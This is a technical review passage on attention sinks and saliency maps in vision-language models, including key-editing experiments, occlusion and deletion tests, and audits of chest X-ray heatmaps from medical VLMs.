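Kang, Kim and colleagues (*See What You Are Told*, 2025) found that some image tokens also act as sinks in the language model inside a VLM. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same irrelevant patches received high attention whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup". The internal vectors of these patches had extremely large values in a few dimensions, and the model's start-of-text token had large values in the same ones.

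Kang and colleagues used these dimensions to detect sinks. For a token with internal vector $x$ of $D$ dimensions, they calculated

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S}\ \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

where $S$ is the set of sink dimensions, which is fixed for each language model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it contains dimensions 1415 and 2533. An image token with a value of at least 20 counts as a visual sink, so its largest sink dimension is at least 20 times the root mean square of all its dimensions.

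Most visual sinks lay in the background. Performance barely changed when the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to the sinks, but it fell substantially when they blocked the same number of random image tokens. Despite their high attention weights, the sinks also contributed less to the text tokens' vectors than other image tokens did. This test identifies sinks by a symptom but does not explain why a query attends to them so strongly.

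### Keys that resemble the text sink's key

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for the cause in the attention keys. They studied ten VLMs on V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs. Each object asked about is marked with a box, and the boxes cover only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of the image tokens.

They averaged the attention from the question's tokens to each image token over all heads in a layer, then divided by the image's total. If $r_j$ is the resulting share for token $j$ and the image has $n$ tokens, an even share is $1/n$. A visual sink is a token outside the target box with

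$$n\,r_j \geq 100$$

so it receives at least 100 times an even share. With about 3,300 image tokens, as in Qwen3-VL, this means at least 3 per cent of the attention within the image. With the 256 patches of the earlier X-ray example it would mean 39 per cent, so counts of sinks are hard to compare between models that divide images differently.

For each model, Zhang and colleagues excluded the first quarter of the layers and chose the layer where sinks received the largest share of the attention within the image. That share was 24 to 81 per cent in seven models and at most 12 per cent in the other three. In the late layers, replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of sinks mostly unchanged, with an overlap of 73 to 92 per cent.

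The language model appears to matter more than the visual encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder, but sinks held 2 per cent in the first, which uses Qwen2.5 as its language model, and 24 per cent in the second, which uses Qwen3. Other differences between the two releases could also explain the gap. The language model's family is not the only influence, since sinks held 66 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 12 per cent in Qwen3-VL-2B.

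Zhang and colleagues then asked whether visual sinks have keys like that of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention. With $k_j$ as the key of image token $j$, $k_{t}$ as the text sink's key and $\bar{k}$ as the average image key, they computed the centred cosine:

$$c_j = \frac{(k_j-\bar{k})\cdot(k_t-\bar{k})}{\lVert k_j-\bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_t-\bar{k}\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the token differs from the average image token in the same direction as the text sink does. Subtracting $\bar{k}$ removes what all the image keys share.

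They measured how well the centred cosine separates sinks from other tokens by AUC, the probability that a random sink scores higher than a random non-sink. Its AUC was at least 0.99 in all seven models with strong sinks. The length of the internal vector, the signal associated with earlier detectors, had an AUC as low as 0.25 in one model, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The cosine can have a high AUC and still fail to identify individual sinks, because sinks are rare. Gemma-4-E2B has about 1,080 image tokens and fewer than three sinks per image. At an AUC of 0.99, about ten other tokens rank above a typical sink, and only 7 per cent of the top-ranked tokens were sinks.

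### Editing the keys

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the direction causes the attention by editing keys in four models, using 20 images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the sink keys reduced their share of attention from 68 per cent to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66 per cent. The researchers also gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, which then received 91 to 97 per cent of the attention within the image. This is much stronger evidence than the AUC because it shows that editing the direction can both remove a sink and create one.

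For the full edit, they selected image tokens with a centred cosine above 0.5 and changed their keys as follows:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j\cdot\hat{u} - \underset{i}{\mathrm{median}}\,(k_i\cdot\hat{u})\right)\hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the text sink's key scaled to length 1, and the median is over the image tokens. The edit gives a sink's key a typical component along $\hat{u}$ and leaves the rest of the key unchanged. If more than 2 per cent of the image tokens pass the threshold, the layer stays unedited, because the direction is then a feature of the image as a whole.

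In an invented two-dimensional example, $\hat{u} = (1, 0)$ and the median component along it is −1. A sink has the key $(6, 1)$ and a patch on the target has the key $(-1, 3)$. For the query $(2, 1)$, their scores before scaling and softmax are 13 and 1. The edit changes the sink's key to $(-1, 1)$, which lowers its score to −1. The target patch now scores higher than the sink, although its own score has not changed.

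The table gives results for some of the models on V\*. The "hit rate" is the percentage of images in which the most-attended image token lies in the target box, averaged over the layers the researchers examined.

| Model | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Hit rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0 → 47% | 73 → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0 → 41% | 73 → 73% |
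| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0 → 72% | 71 → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0 → 16% | 50 → 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 28 → 23% | 68 → 61% |

In the first four models, the map changed dramatically but the answers hardly did. Most of the attention went back to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. This is why Zhang and colleagues call visual sinks "borrowed". At the layers where they were strongest, visual sinks held 29 to 77 per cent of a head's attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of its output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the typical image token's, an extreme case of the gap between weight and contribution.

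The edit can lower accuracy, as it did in the smallest Qwen model. In an early layer, it moved some tokens in the wrong direction and created a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times the attention it would get under an even split. Applying the edit only to the upper three quarters of the layers restored accuracy to about its unedited level.

Deleting the brightest patches from a finished map works less well than the key edit. Over the same layers, deletion raised the hit rate of Qwen3-VL-8B to 20 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has no strong sinks, 85 per cent of the tokens with more than 100 times an even share of attention were inside the target box, so the deleted tokens were mostly part of the target.

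The improvement from 0 to 47 per cent also depends on which layers are averaged. Qwen3-VL-8B's unedited map from its best single layer already hit the target in 80 per cent of images. The model's sinks appear about halfway through the network and dominate the later layers. Similarly, heads that gave most of their image attention to sinks gave the target less than an even share. A plain average therefore mixes layers and heads that locate the target with others that attend mainly to sinks.

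### Gemma-4, which uses its sinks

Three of the seven models with strong sinks belong to the Gemma-4 family, and the explanation above does not fit them. In most of their layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. When a large image separates the start of the text from the question, the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens receive 63 to 81 per cent of the attention within the image.

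Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60 per cent to 14–19 per cent. The text before the image received 37–49 per cent, though little of that went to the text sink. Shrinking the image also removes detail, so the test does not isolate the effect of the window.

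The Gemma sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Their contribution was at least as long as the head's entire output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancelled it. On V\*, the key edit changed Gemma-4-12B's answer probabilities considerably but did not clean the map. The probabilities barely changed on another benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues have not found out why.

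A bright background patch can therefore be almost irrelevant in Qwen3-VL but important in Gemma-4, and readers cannot tell the two cases apart from the heatmap's colours. The finding also fits the earlier result that blocking sink tokens in small Gemma-4 models changed their answers.

### Moving attention back to the image

Some researchers regard the attention on sinks as misplaced and try to use it better. Kang and colleagues take a fraction $p$ of the attention on all sinks and share it among the other image tokens in proportion to their current weights. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sinks and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of other image tokens, then for each $j$ in $\mathcal{V}$,

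$$\alpha'_j = \alpha_j + \Omega\,\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{V}}\alpha_i}, \qquad \Omega = p\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}}\alpha_i$$

They set $p$ to 0.6 and applied the change only to heads that place at least 20 per cent of their attention on the image, and most of that outside the visual sinks. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, and from 3.3 to 9.3 on a harder test of visual detail. The newer Qwen2-VL-7B gained only 0.2 points on GQA. When they applied the change to every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing usable answers and scored zero.

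These gains do not show that attention on visual sinks was the problem, because $\mathcal{S}$ includes text sinks too. Suppose a selected head gives 0.60 of its attention to a text sink, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.20 to other patches and 0.15 to other words. Redistribution raises the other patches' share from 0.20 to 0.59. Taking attention from the visual sinks alone would raise that share only to 0.23, so most of the increase comes from giving the image more attention overall.

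Zhang and colleagues moved attention from visual sinks alone. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised attention to the target by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same. Kang and colleagues used different models and questions, so both results can be right. Still, the unchanged accuracy is a problem for anyone who reads attention as a measure of how much a model relies on the evidence.

In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) steer attention with a mask of regions that another vision model selects. They find that the early and late layers of a VLM attend to much the same regions for different questions, while attention in the middle layers shifts with the question. In one photograph, middle-layer attention moved to a menu board when they asked for the price of an espresso, and to a wall clock when they asked the time.

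Song and Yoo's method adds 5 to the attention scores of patches inside the mask and subtracts 2 from the others. After softmax, this difference of 7 increases the attention weight of a patch inside the mask relative to one outside by a factor of $e^7$, or about 1,100. An attention map from the edited layer will then highlight the mask almost by construction. Two of the three mask sources do not receive the question. Song and Yoo report improved answers, but their main results use the best layer for each benchmark, and they describe these results as an upper bound on the effect.

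A different approach is to keep the model unchanged and subtract the constant part from the map. Qi, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance*, record how much attention to each patch increases from one token of the question to the next:

$$\Delta_{i,j} = \max(\alpha_{i,j} - \alpha_{i-1,j},\,0)$$

They average these increases over nouns, verbs and other informative words. A sink with the same weight at every word gets a score of zero. On 1,000 photographs, the share of the map inside the named object's box was 11.9 times the box's share of the image, compared with 5.4 times for ordinary attention. But a patch that the model uses throughout the question would also get a score of zero if its weight never changed, even if the answer depended on it.

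### Information in sinks

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some sinks carry useful information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, three to five patches per image had a norm above 100 when they left the visual encoder, and the language model gave them about seven times as much attention as other patches. Inside the language model, these patches had large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, which differ from the dimensions Kang and colleagues used. LLaVA therefore has at least two kinds of visual sink, one from the encoder and one from the language model.

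To see what the encoder's sinks contained, Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through the language model in isolation and recorded the words they produced. For 300 photographs of cats, the sinks produced words strongly associated with cats, much more than other patches did. They then gave the language model only the sinks or only the other patches. With the sinks alone, the model did well on questions about the general content of simple images. Leaving the sinks out improved its performance on questions about local detail in complex images.

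*Let ViT Speak* (2026) suggests a similar role for sinks in GenLIP, a model that processes image and text in a single transformer. GenLIP is trained only to predict text, so it tends to compress useful information into a few image tokens that all the text tokens can attend to.

This seems to contradict the finding that models do not use visual sinks, but the studies may concern different tokens. In LLaVA, each of the encoder's sinks received about 1.1 per cent of the attention, compared with 0.15 per cent for an ordinary patch. Zhang and colleagues counted a token as a sink only if it received 100 times an even share of the attention in a single layer. The tasks also differ, since V\* asks about small details, and Luo and colleagues would not expect the encoder's sinks to help with those. Unchanged accuracy on V\* therefore does not show that the same sinks would be irrelevant to a question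 such as "Does this X-ray look normal?"

The distinction also complicates redistribution, because Kang and colleagues' detector looks for large values in the language model's original sink dimensions and could miss sinks from the encoder. Those encoder sinks would then receive part of the redistributed attention, and some of the benefit might come from strengthening them at the expense of the language model's sinks.

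### Position effects in similarity maps

Maps that compare patch vectors with a word's vector can also favour certain positions, even though they do not use attention weights directly. *Needle in a Patched Haystack* (Zimmermann and Boussard, 2025) tested this on the document search system ColPali, the related ColQwen, and the general VLM Gemma-3.

They divided an image into a grid that matched the model's own patches and inserted one special patch. They repeated this for every position in the grid, so they could see how the map's success depended on location alone. Four sets of images became progressively more like real documents:

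| Images | Special patch | Other patches |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Black | White |
| Single word | Contains a word | Blank |
| Multiple words | Contains the target word | Contain a different word |
| Text | Contains the target word | Contain unrelated filler text |

For each map, they recorded whether the special patch had the highest score, what fraction of patches outranked it, and how far the highest-scoring patch was from it. Together, these measures distinguish a map that narrowly misses the special patch from one that peaks in the opposite corner.

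On the black-and-white images, ColPali's highest score never fell on the special patch, wherever that patch was placed. It usually ranked near the top, so the model had detected it to some extent. The map was also poor along the image's borders, and an O-shaped group of patches near the bottom-left corner behaved differently from the rest of the grid. Zimmermann and Boussard traced the O-shape to abnormal vectors from ColPali's visual encoder.

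ColQwen's success depended on position in a different way. On the same images, it found the special patch every time at some positions and never at others, and on the single-word images its results changed gradually towards the bottom-left corner. Zimmermann and Boussard suggest position encodings, the training data or the transformer architecture as possible causes, but did not test them.

Localisation improved as the images became more like documents, so the black-and-white grids probably exaggerate the problem for everyday use. The tests also contain no scanned pages. But they show that position can change a map while the content of the special patch stays the same, which ordinary documents could not show as clearly.

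Zimmermann and Boussard object that cosine similarity has no direct link to a model's decision. This is true of a VLM that generates an answer, but too strong for ColPali, which ranks pages by adding up each query term's highest match score. If the highest score for "Kazakhstan" falls on the wrong patch, that patch still determines the term's contribution to the page's score. The map is then faithful to the calculation but misleading about where the word is on the page.

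### Whether a cleaned map measures reliance

Removing sinks eliminates one known source of construct-irrelevant variance. In the four models where the key edit worked, the answers were nearly unchanged, which is good evidence that the most conspicuous patches had little to do with those answers on V\*, but not that the answers relied on the patches that became bright afterwards. Cleaning lowered attention to the tokens that had outranked the target without increasing attention to the target itself.

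The remaining scores can be very small. After the edit, Qwen3-VL-8B's text sink received an average of 67 per cent of the question's attention, leaving at most 33 per cent for the image. The brightest image token held about 4 per cent of the image's share, or at most about 1.3 per cent of the total, but would still appear bright red after rescaling.

The edit also leaves some position effects behind. In the late layers of every model, the most-attended token was still on the edge of the image several times more often than expected by chance. The problem was worst in Pixtral-12B, whose original map had a sink at the same grid position in almost every layer.

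The higher hit rate shows that the map better matches a box around the target object. As with a radiologist's box, this is evidence about where the answer could be found. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 27 per cent of the V\* questions incorrectly, and in those cases the map may have highlighted the target even though the model did not use it properly.

Zhang and colleagues also used the attention maps to crop images. When a model became uncertain while reasoning, they gave it the most-attended region of the original photograph as a second image. Over 28 combinations of model and benchmark, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw map. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop contained the centre of a target box 90 per cent of the time with the cleaned map and 22 per cent with the raw one.

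A cleaned map is therefore better at identifying regions to crop and show the model again. But if the crop corrects a wrong answer, that suggests the model did not make full use of the region the first time, perhaps because it received the region at low resolution. The map may therefore have located evidence that the model did not rely on for its first answer.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether altering the regions that the cleaned map highlights affects the answer more than altering other regions of the same size. Without that test, the cleaned map is better evidence of where the relevant object is than of what the answer depended on.

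## Tests that hide or alter image regions

Removing attention sinks from a map does not show whether the model's answer depends on the regions highlighted afterwards. Researchers test this by changing the image and asking the model the same question again. These experiments can show whether the model uses the image at all. If it doesn't, no map over the image can explain its answer. They can also show whether a map marks the parts of the image that the model uses.

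### Removing the whole image

Text-only agreement is the percentage of questions for which a model gives the same answer with and without the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite 99.1 per cent for LLaVA-RAD, a radiology VLM, from their companion work. For MedGemma-4B, another medical VLM, the figure was up to 77.9 per cent after fine-tuning in every layer.

These figures need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often the model gives each answer. If a model answers "no" to 90 per cent of questions, with or without the image, two unrelated sets of such answers would agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ per cent of the time. An agreement of 99.1 per cent would still be far above chance, but 77.9 per cent would be slightly below it. If the model said "yes" and "no" equally often, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and 77.9 per cent would be well above it.

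Agreement also doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the answer the same. If the image raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.95, the model uses the image, but it answers "yes" either way.

The result depends on the questions too. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on V\*'s questions about small details. Blanking the image reduced one model's accuracy from 84.5 to 22.8 per cent on a subset of fewer than 60 questions. A model can hardly guess the colour of a particular scarf without seeing it, but "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" has a likely answer even without the X-ray.

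MM-SHAP, a measure by Parcalabescu and Frank, is more sensitive because it uses probabilities. It computes a SHAP score $\phi_j$ for every word and image region, then compares the totals:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in V} |\phi_j|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of words and $V$ the set of image regions. If two words score 0.5 and −0.1 and two regions score 0.3 and 0.1, the text share is $0.6/1.0$, or 60 per cent. The formula uses absolute values because an input that counts against the answer still affects it.

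*AnswerMap* (2026), which presents a new type of saliency map, cites Parcalabescu and Frank's finding that text contributes most to a VLM's output. The answers can still be grounded in the image. When a yes-or-no question is asked about an X-ray, its wording limits the answer to "yes" or "no", so the text can contribute a large share even if the X-ray determines which of the two the model gives.

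### Comparing a map with the effects of hiding patches

Once a model is known to use the image, an occlusion map can show which patches matter, and a rank correlation can measure how closely its ranking of the patches matches an attention map's. This invented example has four patches, with rank 1 for the highest score.

| Patch | Attention rank | Occlusion rank | Difference $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
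| Heart | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Left lung | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right lung | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With $n = 4$ patches, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

The value is positive even though hiding the brightest patch on the attention map has only the third-largest effect. It is weak evidence of agreement, because 9 of the 24 possible orders of four patches give 0.4 or more.

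A real X-ray with 256 patches gives a more stable correlation, but every patch counts equally. If only 20 patches noticeably affect the answer, the correlation depends mostly on how the two maps rank the other 236.

Deletion and insertion tests give more weight to the patches that the map scores highest. A deletion test hides patches from highest score to lowest and records the model's output after each step. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for the full image, and hiding the heart, left lung, right lung and background lowers it by 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, whatever the order. A map that ranks them in this order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under this curve, with the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, is 0.275. The reverse order gives 0.725. A smaller area is better because the probability fell earlier.

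An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring patches first, so a larger area under the curve is better. In this example the two tests give the same information, because each patch has a fixed effect. They differ when evidence is redundant. If either of two patches is enough to produce the answer, deleting one changes nothing, but restoring one to a blank image brings the answer back.

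### An audit of chest X-ray heatmaps

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the heatmaps of medical VLMs with radiologists' annotations and with occlusion maps, and ran insertion and deletion tests. They studied MedGemma-4B before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning only layers 15 to 19, and after fine-tuning all 34 layers. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, and the chest X-ray model CheXagent. Two image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, served as positive controls. The tests should succeed on these classifiers, which makes a failure on other models informative.

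The attention maps averaged the weights from the last text token over all heads in layers 10 to 20. On 637 questions from PadChest, a public dataset with radiologists' boxes, the original MedGemma's attention covered the true box less than it covered the control boxes. The coverage score was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.052 for a distant random box and 0.048 for a box of random size.

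To make the occlusion maps, the researchers covered each of 256 patches in turn with a uniform grey and recorded how much the model's margin in favour of its answer fell. They used a coarser grid of 64 patches for Qwen3-VL to save memory. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two maps, and how much of each map lay inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Correlation | Attention in the box | Occlusion effects in the box |
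|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Every 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that none of the VLMs they evaluated meets both of their conditions for a faithful heatmap. MedGemma and Qwen3-VL use the image, but their attention does not follow the patches that affect their output. LLaVA-RAD's attention agrees slightly with its occlusion map, but the model barely uses the image.

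The 99.1 per cent figure supports the claim about LLaVA-RAD better than the occlusion results do. The paper also cites the 0.5 per cent in the last column. But if this is a share of the map's total, as it is for attention, it shows where the effects fell, not how large they were. Large effects outside the box would give the same figure.

The negative correlations are reliable but tiny. Squaring −0.098 gives about 0.01, so the attention ranks account for roughly 1 per cent of the variation in the occlusion ranks. The confidence intervals are narrow because the correlations are averaged over hundreds of images, not because the relationship is strong.

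The sign also changed on a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, where the three MedGemma versions had correlations of +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053 on 300 questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that the sign depends on the dataset and treat this as another reason not to trust the maps. The change also weakens the claim that attention points away from the important patches. Both datasets support the more modest conclusion that averaged attention in these models is almost uninformative about the effects of single patches.

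A further comparison raises doubts about the occlusion maps. When the researchers ranked patches by the size of the change in either direction, the original MedGemma's occlusion map correlated negatively with raw attention (−0.263), attention rollout (−0.257) and integrated gradients (−0.276). These three methods work very differently. They could all be wrong in the same way, but the grey squares used for occlusion could also be responsible. A grey square is much less conspicuous on tissue of similar brightness than on the black border of an X-ray. If the model reacts to conspicuous squares, the border will seem important, and any method that highlights the body will correlate negatively with the occlusion map. The researchers found no positive correlation with other fills either, which makes the grey squares a less likely explanation for the lack of agreement, though they could still account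 for part of the negative values.

### How far the controls separate the models

Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the failure must lie in the VLMs' heatmaps because the classifiers pass the same tests. Their figures support this, but not clearly enough to establish it. The next table compares DenseNet121 with one of the better VLM results on 643 cases from CheXlocalize, where radiologists outlined the findings. A gain is the improvement over a shuffled comparison, and average precision measures how well a map ranks pixels inside the outline above those outside it.

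| Score | DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 tuned, gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Gain in pointing game | +12.5 | +17.1 |
| Share of map inside the outline | 20.9% | 17.6% |
| Average precision | 0.306 | 0.279 |
| Gain in average precision | +0.074 | +0.103 |

The control did better on two scores and worse on three. Raw attention from the fully tuned MedGemma had a hit rate of 42.9 per cent, also higher than the control's, and 21.4 per cent of the map fell inside the outline. Both classifiers beat the shuffled comparison with high statistical significance, but so did MedGemma's best maps, on at least one score for 8 of the 10 findings.

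The control does separate DenseNet121's maps from the weaker ones. Attention rollout hit the outline in 0.3 per cent of cases, LLaVA-RAD's attention in 0.2 per cent and Qwen3-VL's in none.

The control is even less useful for the tests that alter the image. The researchers do not report the correlation between the classifiers' Grad-CAM maps and occlusion maps, so it is unclear whether −0.098 is unusually bad. In an insertion test, DenseNet121's map scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. They call this difference of 0.024 a real effect, but they call the VLMs' differences, which were no larger than 0.024, uniformly small. A classifier built to rely on a planted marker would be a better control, because the correct map would be known.

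The audit's result for CheXagent is easier to interpret because the audit tested the model's decision without using a map. The researchers hid the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. The difference was 0.568 on VinDr-CXR and 0.038 on PadChest, where the confidence interval included zero. A model can therefore rely on the annotated region in one dataset without clearly doing so in another.

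### X-rays on which the annotated region matters

Xiong and colleagues looked for cases in which the right answer to "which region?" is known before anyone draws a map. They started with X-rays on which experts had boxed a finding, and kept a question only if it passed three checks:

1. The VLM answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when RadEdit, an image-editing model, removed the finding from the box.
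3. The answer stayed the same when RadEdit altered everything outside the box.

The second check shows that the answer relies on the boxed region, and the third reduces the chance that any edit would have changed the answer. The researchers ran the checks separately for each of six VLMs and kept 1,880 cases with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning.

In a further test, only 2.3 per cent of questions passed such a filter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.9 per cent for Lingshu-7B, a version of that model with medical training. The other answers were not necessarily all ungrounded, because some were incorrect and RadEdit may not always have removed the finding. But the results cover only a small and unusually clear set of cases.

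Precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the box, is the most informative score here. A model may use only part of the boxed area, so a faithful map need not cover all of it. Gradient-weighted attention covered at least 99.9 per cent of the boxed area in all three datasets, apparently by highlighting nearly the whole image. Its precision is therefore a rough estimate of the precision of an uninformative map.

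| Precision (%) | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention (nearly everything highlighted) | 39 | 8 | 23 |
| Attention rollout | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Single attention head | 48 | 11 | 31 |
| Occlusion | 60 | 22 | 44 |
| MedFocus | 65 | 16 | 41 |

The attention head was only modestly better than highlighting everything, even though the researchers had chosen it for its overlap with experts' boxes. Rollout was much worse. Occlusion did better in all three datasets, but it has an advantage because the filter also works by altering the image and observing the answer. Campbell and Fiske warned that measures that share a method tend to agree.

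MedFocus is the method that Xiong and colleagues propose. It transfers the outlines of 11 anatomical regions, such as the heart and each lung, from a reference X-ray to the patient's. It then paints each region's bounding box black, or a preset combination of boxes, and adds up the falls in the log-probabilities of the words in the original answer:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t} \max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid x_{\setminus c})\big)$$

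Here $y_t$ is word $t$ of the answer, with the preceding words held fixed, and $x_{\setminus c}$ is the X-ray without region $c$. The method uses the region with the largest total as the explanation, but highlights the whole image if no removal lowers the answer's probability by more than a quarter.

Painting over whole organs makes sense for findings that extend over many patches. It also gives MedFocus an advantage in the comparison, because its highlights always have the shape of an organ. ImaGenome supplied both MedFocus's list of regions and one of the three sets of boxes. On ImaGenome, MedFocus's average overlap with the boxes was 54 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for occlusion. On VinDr-CXR, where the boxes cover small findings, MedFocus averaged 15 per cent and occlusion 14 per cent.

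### Deleting what a map highlights

In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) obtained one of the most favourable results for an attention map. They added a visual grounder module to a VLM. It attends to the image whenever the model generates a statement that needs checking, and its output goes back into the model during reasoning. Part of the training rewarded attention that matched a map from a separate vision model.

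The full system answered 83.8 per cent of V\* questions correctly. When the researchers masked the regions that the grounder attended to most, accuracy fell by 47.3 percentage points to 36.5 per cent. Masking the same number of random regions lowered accuracy by only 6.1 points. The answers depended on the high-attention regions, so an attention map can locate evidence that a model needs.

However, the random control is easy to beat on this benchmark. The target objects occupy well under 1 per cent of a typical V\* image, so random masks will usually miss them, while masking the regions highlighted by any map that finds the object will greatly reduce the model's performance. An object detector developed without access to the VLM might have done as well. Zhu and colleagues would need to compare the grounder with such a detector to show that its map reveals something specific to this model.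 The result also concerns a module trained to locate evidence, which ordinary VLMs do not have.

*AnswerMap* builds a map without using attention at all. It cuts the image into, for example, eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model one band at a time, and asks whether the object or text in question is there. With $p_i$ as the probability of "yes" for row $i$ and $q_j$ for column $j$, the score of the cell where they cross is

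$$M_{ij} = p_i\,q_j$$

If the model assigns 90 per cent confidence to a row and 80 per cent to a column, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. The map needs 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. When two matching objects lie in different rows and columns, the map also highlights the two empty cells where their bands cross.

The paper tests the maps on questions that Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly. The questions come from TextVQA, which covers writing in photographs, and GQA, which covers objects and their relations. The test greys out the 8 highest-scoring of the image's 64 cells and counts how often the answer changes.

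| Cells deleted according to | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues) | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random choice | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did about twice as well as chance on TextVQA and no better than chance on GQA. These results are for the raw weights of one layer, including any sinks, so they do not show how a cleaned map would do. Gradient-weighted attention did much better, which shows that internal measures can find important regions. The new method beat occlusion by less than one point on TextVQA in each of the other three models.

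These percentages support the maps on average. They are weaker support for the map of any single answer, because 47 per cent of the TextVQA answers and 78 per cent of the GQA answers did not change when the region that AnswerMap highlighted was deleted.

The reason may be that the bands are used to answer a different question from the user's. A model can recognise a tennis racket in a strip of the photograph and still answer "Is there a tennis racket?" from the wording alone. The map would then highlight the racket even though the original answer did not rely on it. *AnswerMap* says that reliance on the image is guaranteed by construction. That guarantee holds for a location calculated from the map, but not for the answer the model gave when it saw the whole image.

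### Changing attention instead of the image

Attention blocking leaves the image intact and cuts a connection inside the model. To stop a word from attending to a patch, the researcher sets that attention score to minus infinity before softmax. The weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. A broader version disables an entire head. Blocking avoids unnatural images, but it can produce unnatural internal vectors. Information that has already moved from the patch to another token can also still reach the word.

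Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, used it to find heads on which VLMs depend when they locate objects. They asked each model to draw a box around a described object, and gave each head a score for every image:

$$s_{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t \in Q}\sum_{j \in R} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}$$

$Q$ is the set of output tokens and $R$ is the set of patches that overlap the correct box, so the score is the attention that a head gives to the object while the model writes its answer. The researchers averaged this score over images and called the top 20 heads visual retrieval heads, which are about 2 per cent of a model's heads.

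Masking these heads nearly eliminated the models' ability to locate objects. On RefCOCO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew a correct box about 7 per cent of the time with these heads masked, compared with 86 per cent with 20 random heads masked. The model could still write boxes in the right format but put them in the wrong place. The effect appeared in all 11 VLMs and extended to questions without boxes. On Spatial457, a test of spatial reasoning, masking these heads lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 78.2 to 36.9 per cent, while masking random heads lowered it to 76.4 per cent.

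This is strong evidence that attention affects what VLMs do with an image, but the effect of masking heads depends on how they are selected. Masking the heads that Park and colleagues selected by attention from the output tokens had a larger effect than masking those they selected by attention from the question's tokens, or those that Kang and colleagues had chosen for compact attention. A map can therefore highlight the right object even when masking the heads that produced it would have little effect on the model's output.

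The experiment does not validate the map for any individual answer. Disabling a head removes everything it does, including its attention to words, so the experiment does not test the scores of particular patches. Random heads are also a lenient control, because many of them may attend little to the image. A stricter control would use heads that attend to the image just as much but to different regions. Park and colleagues note that attention weights mainly show where a head gets its information, not what that information is.

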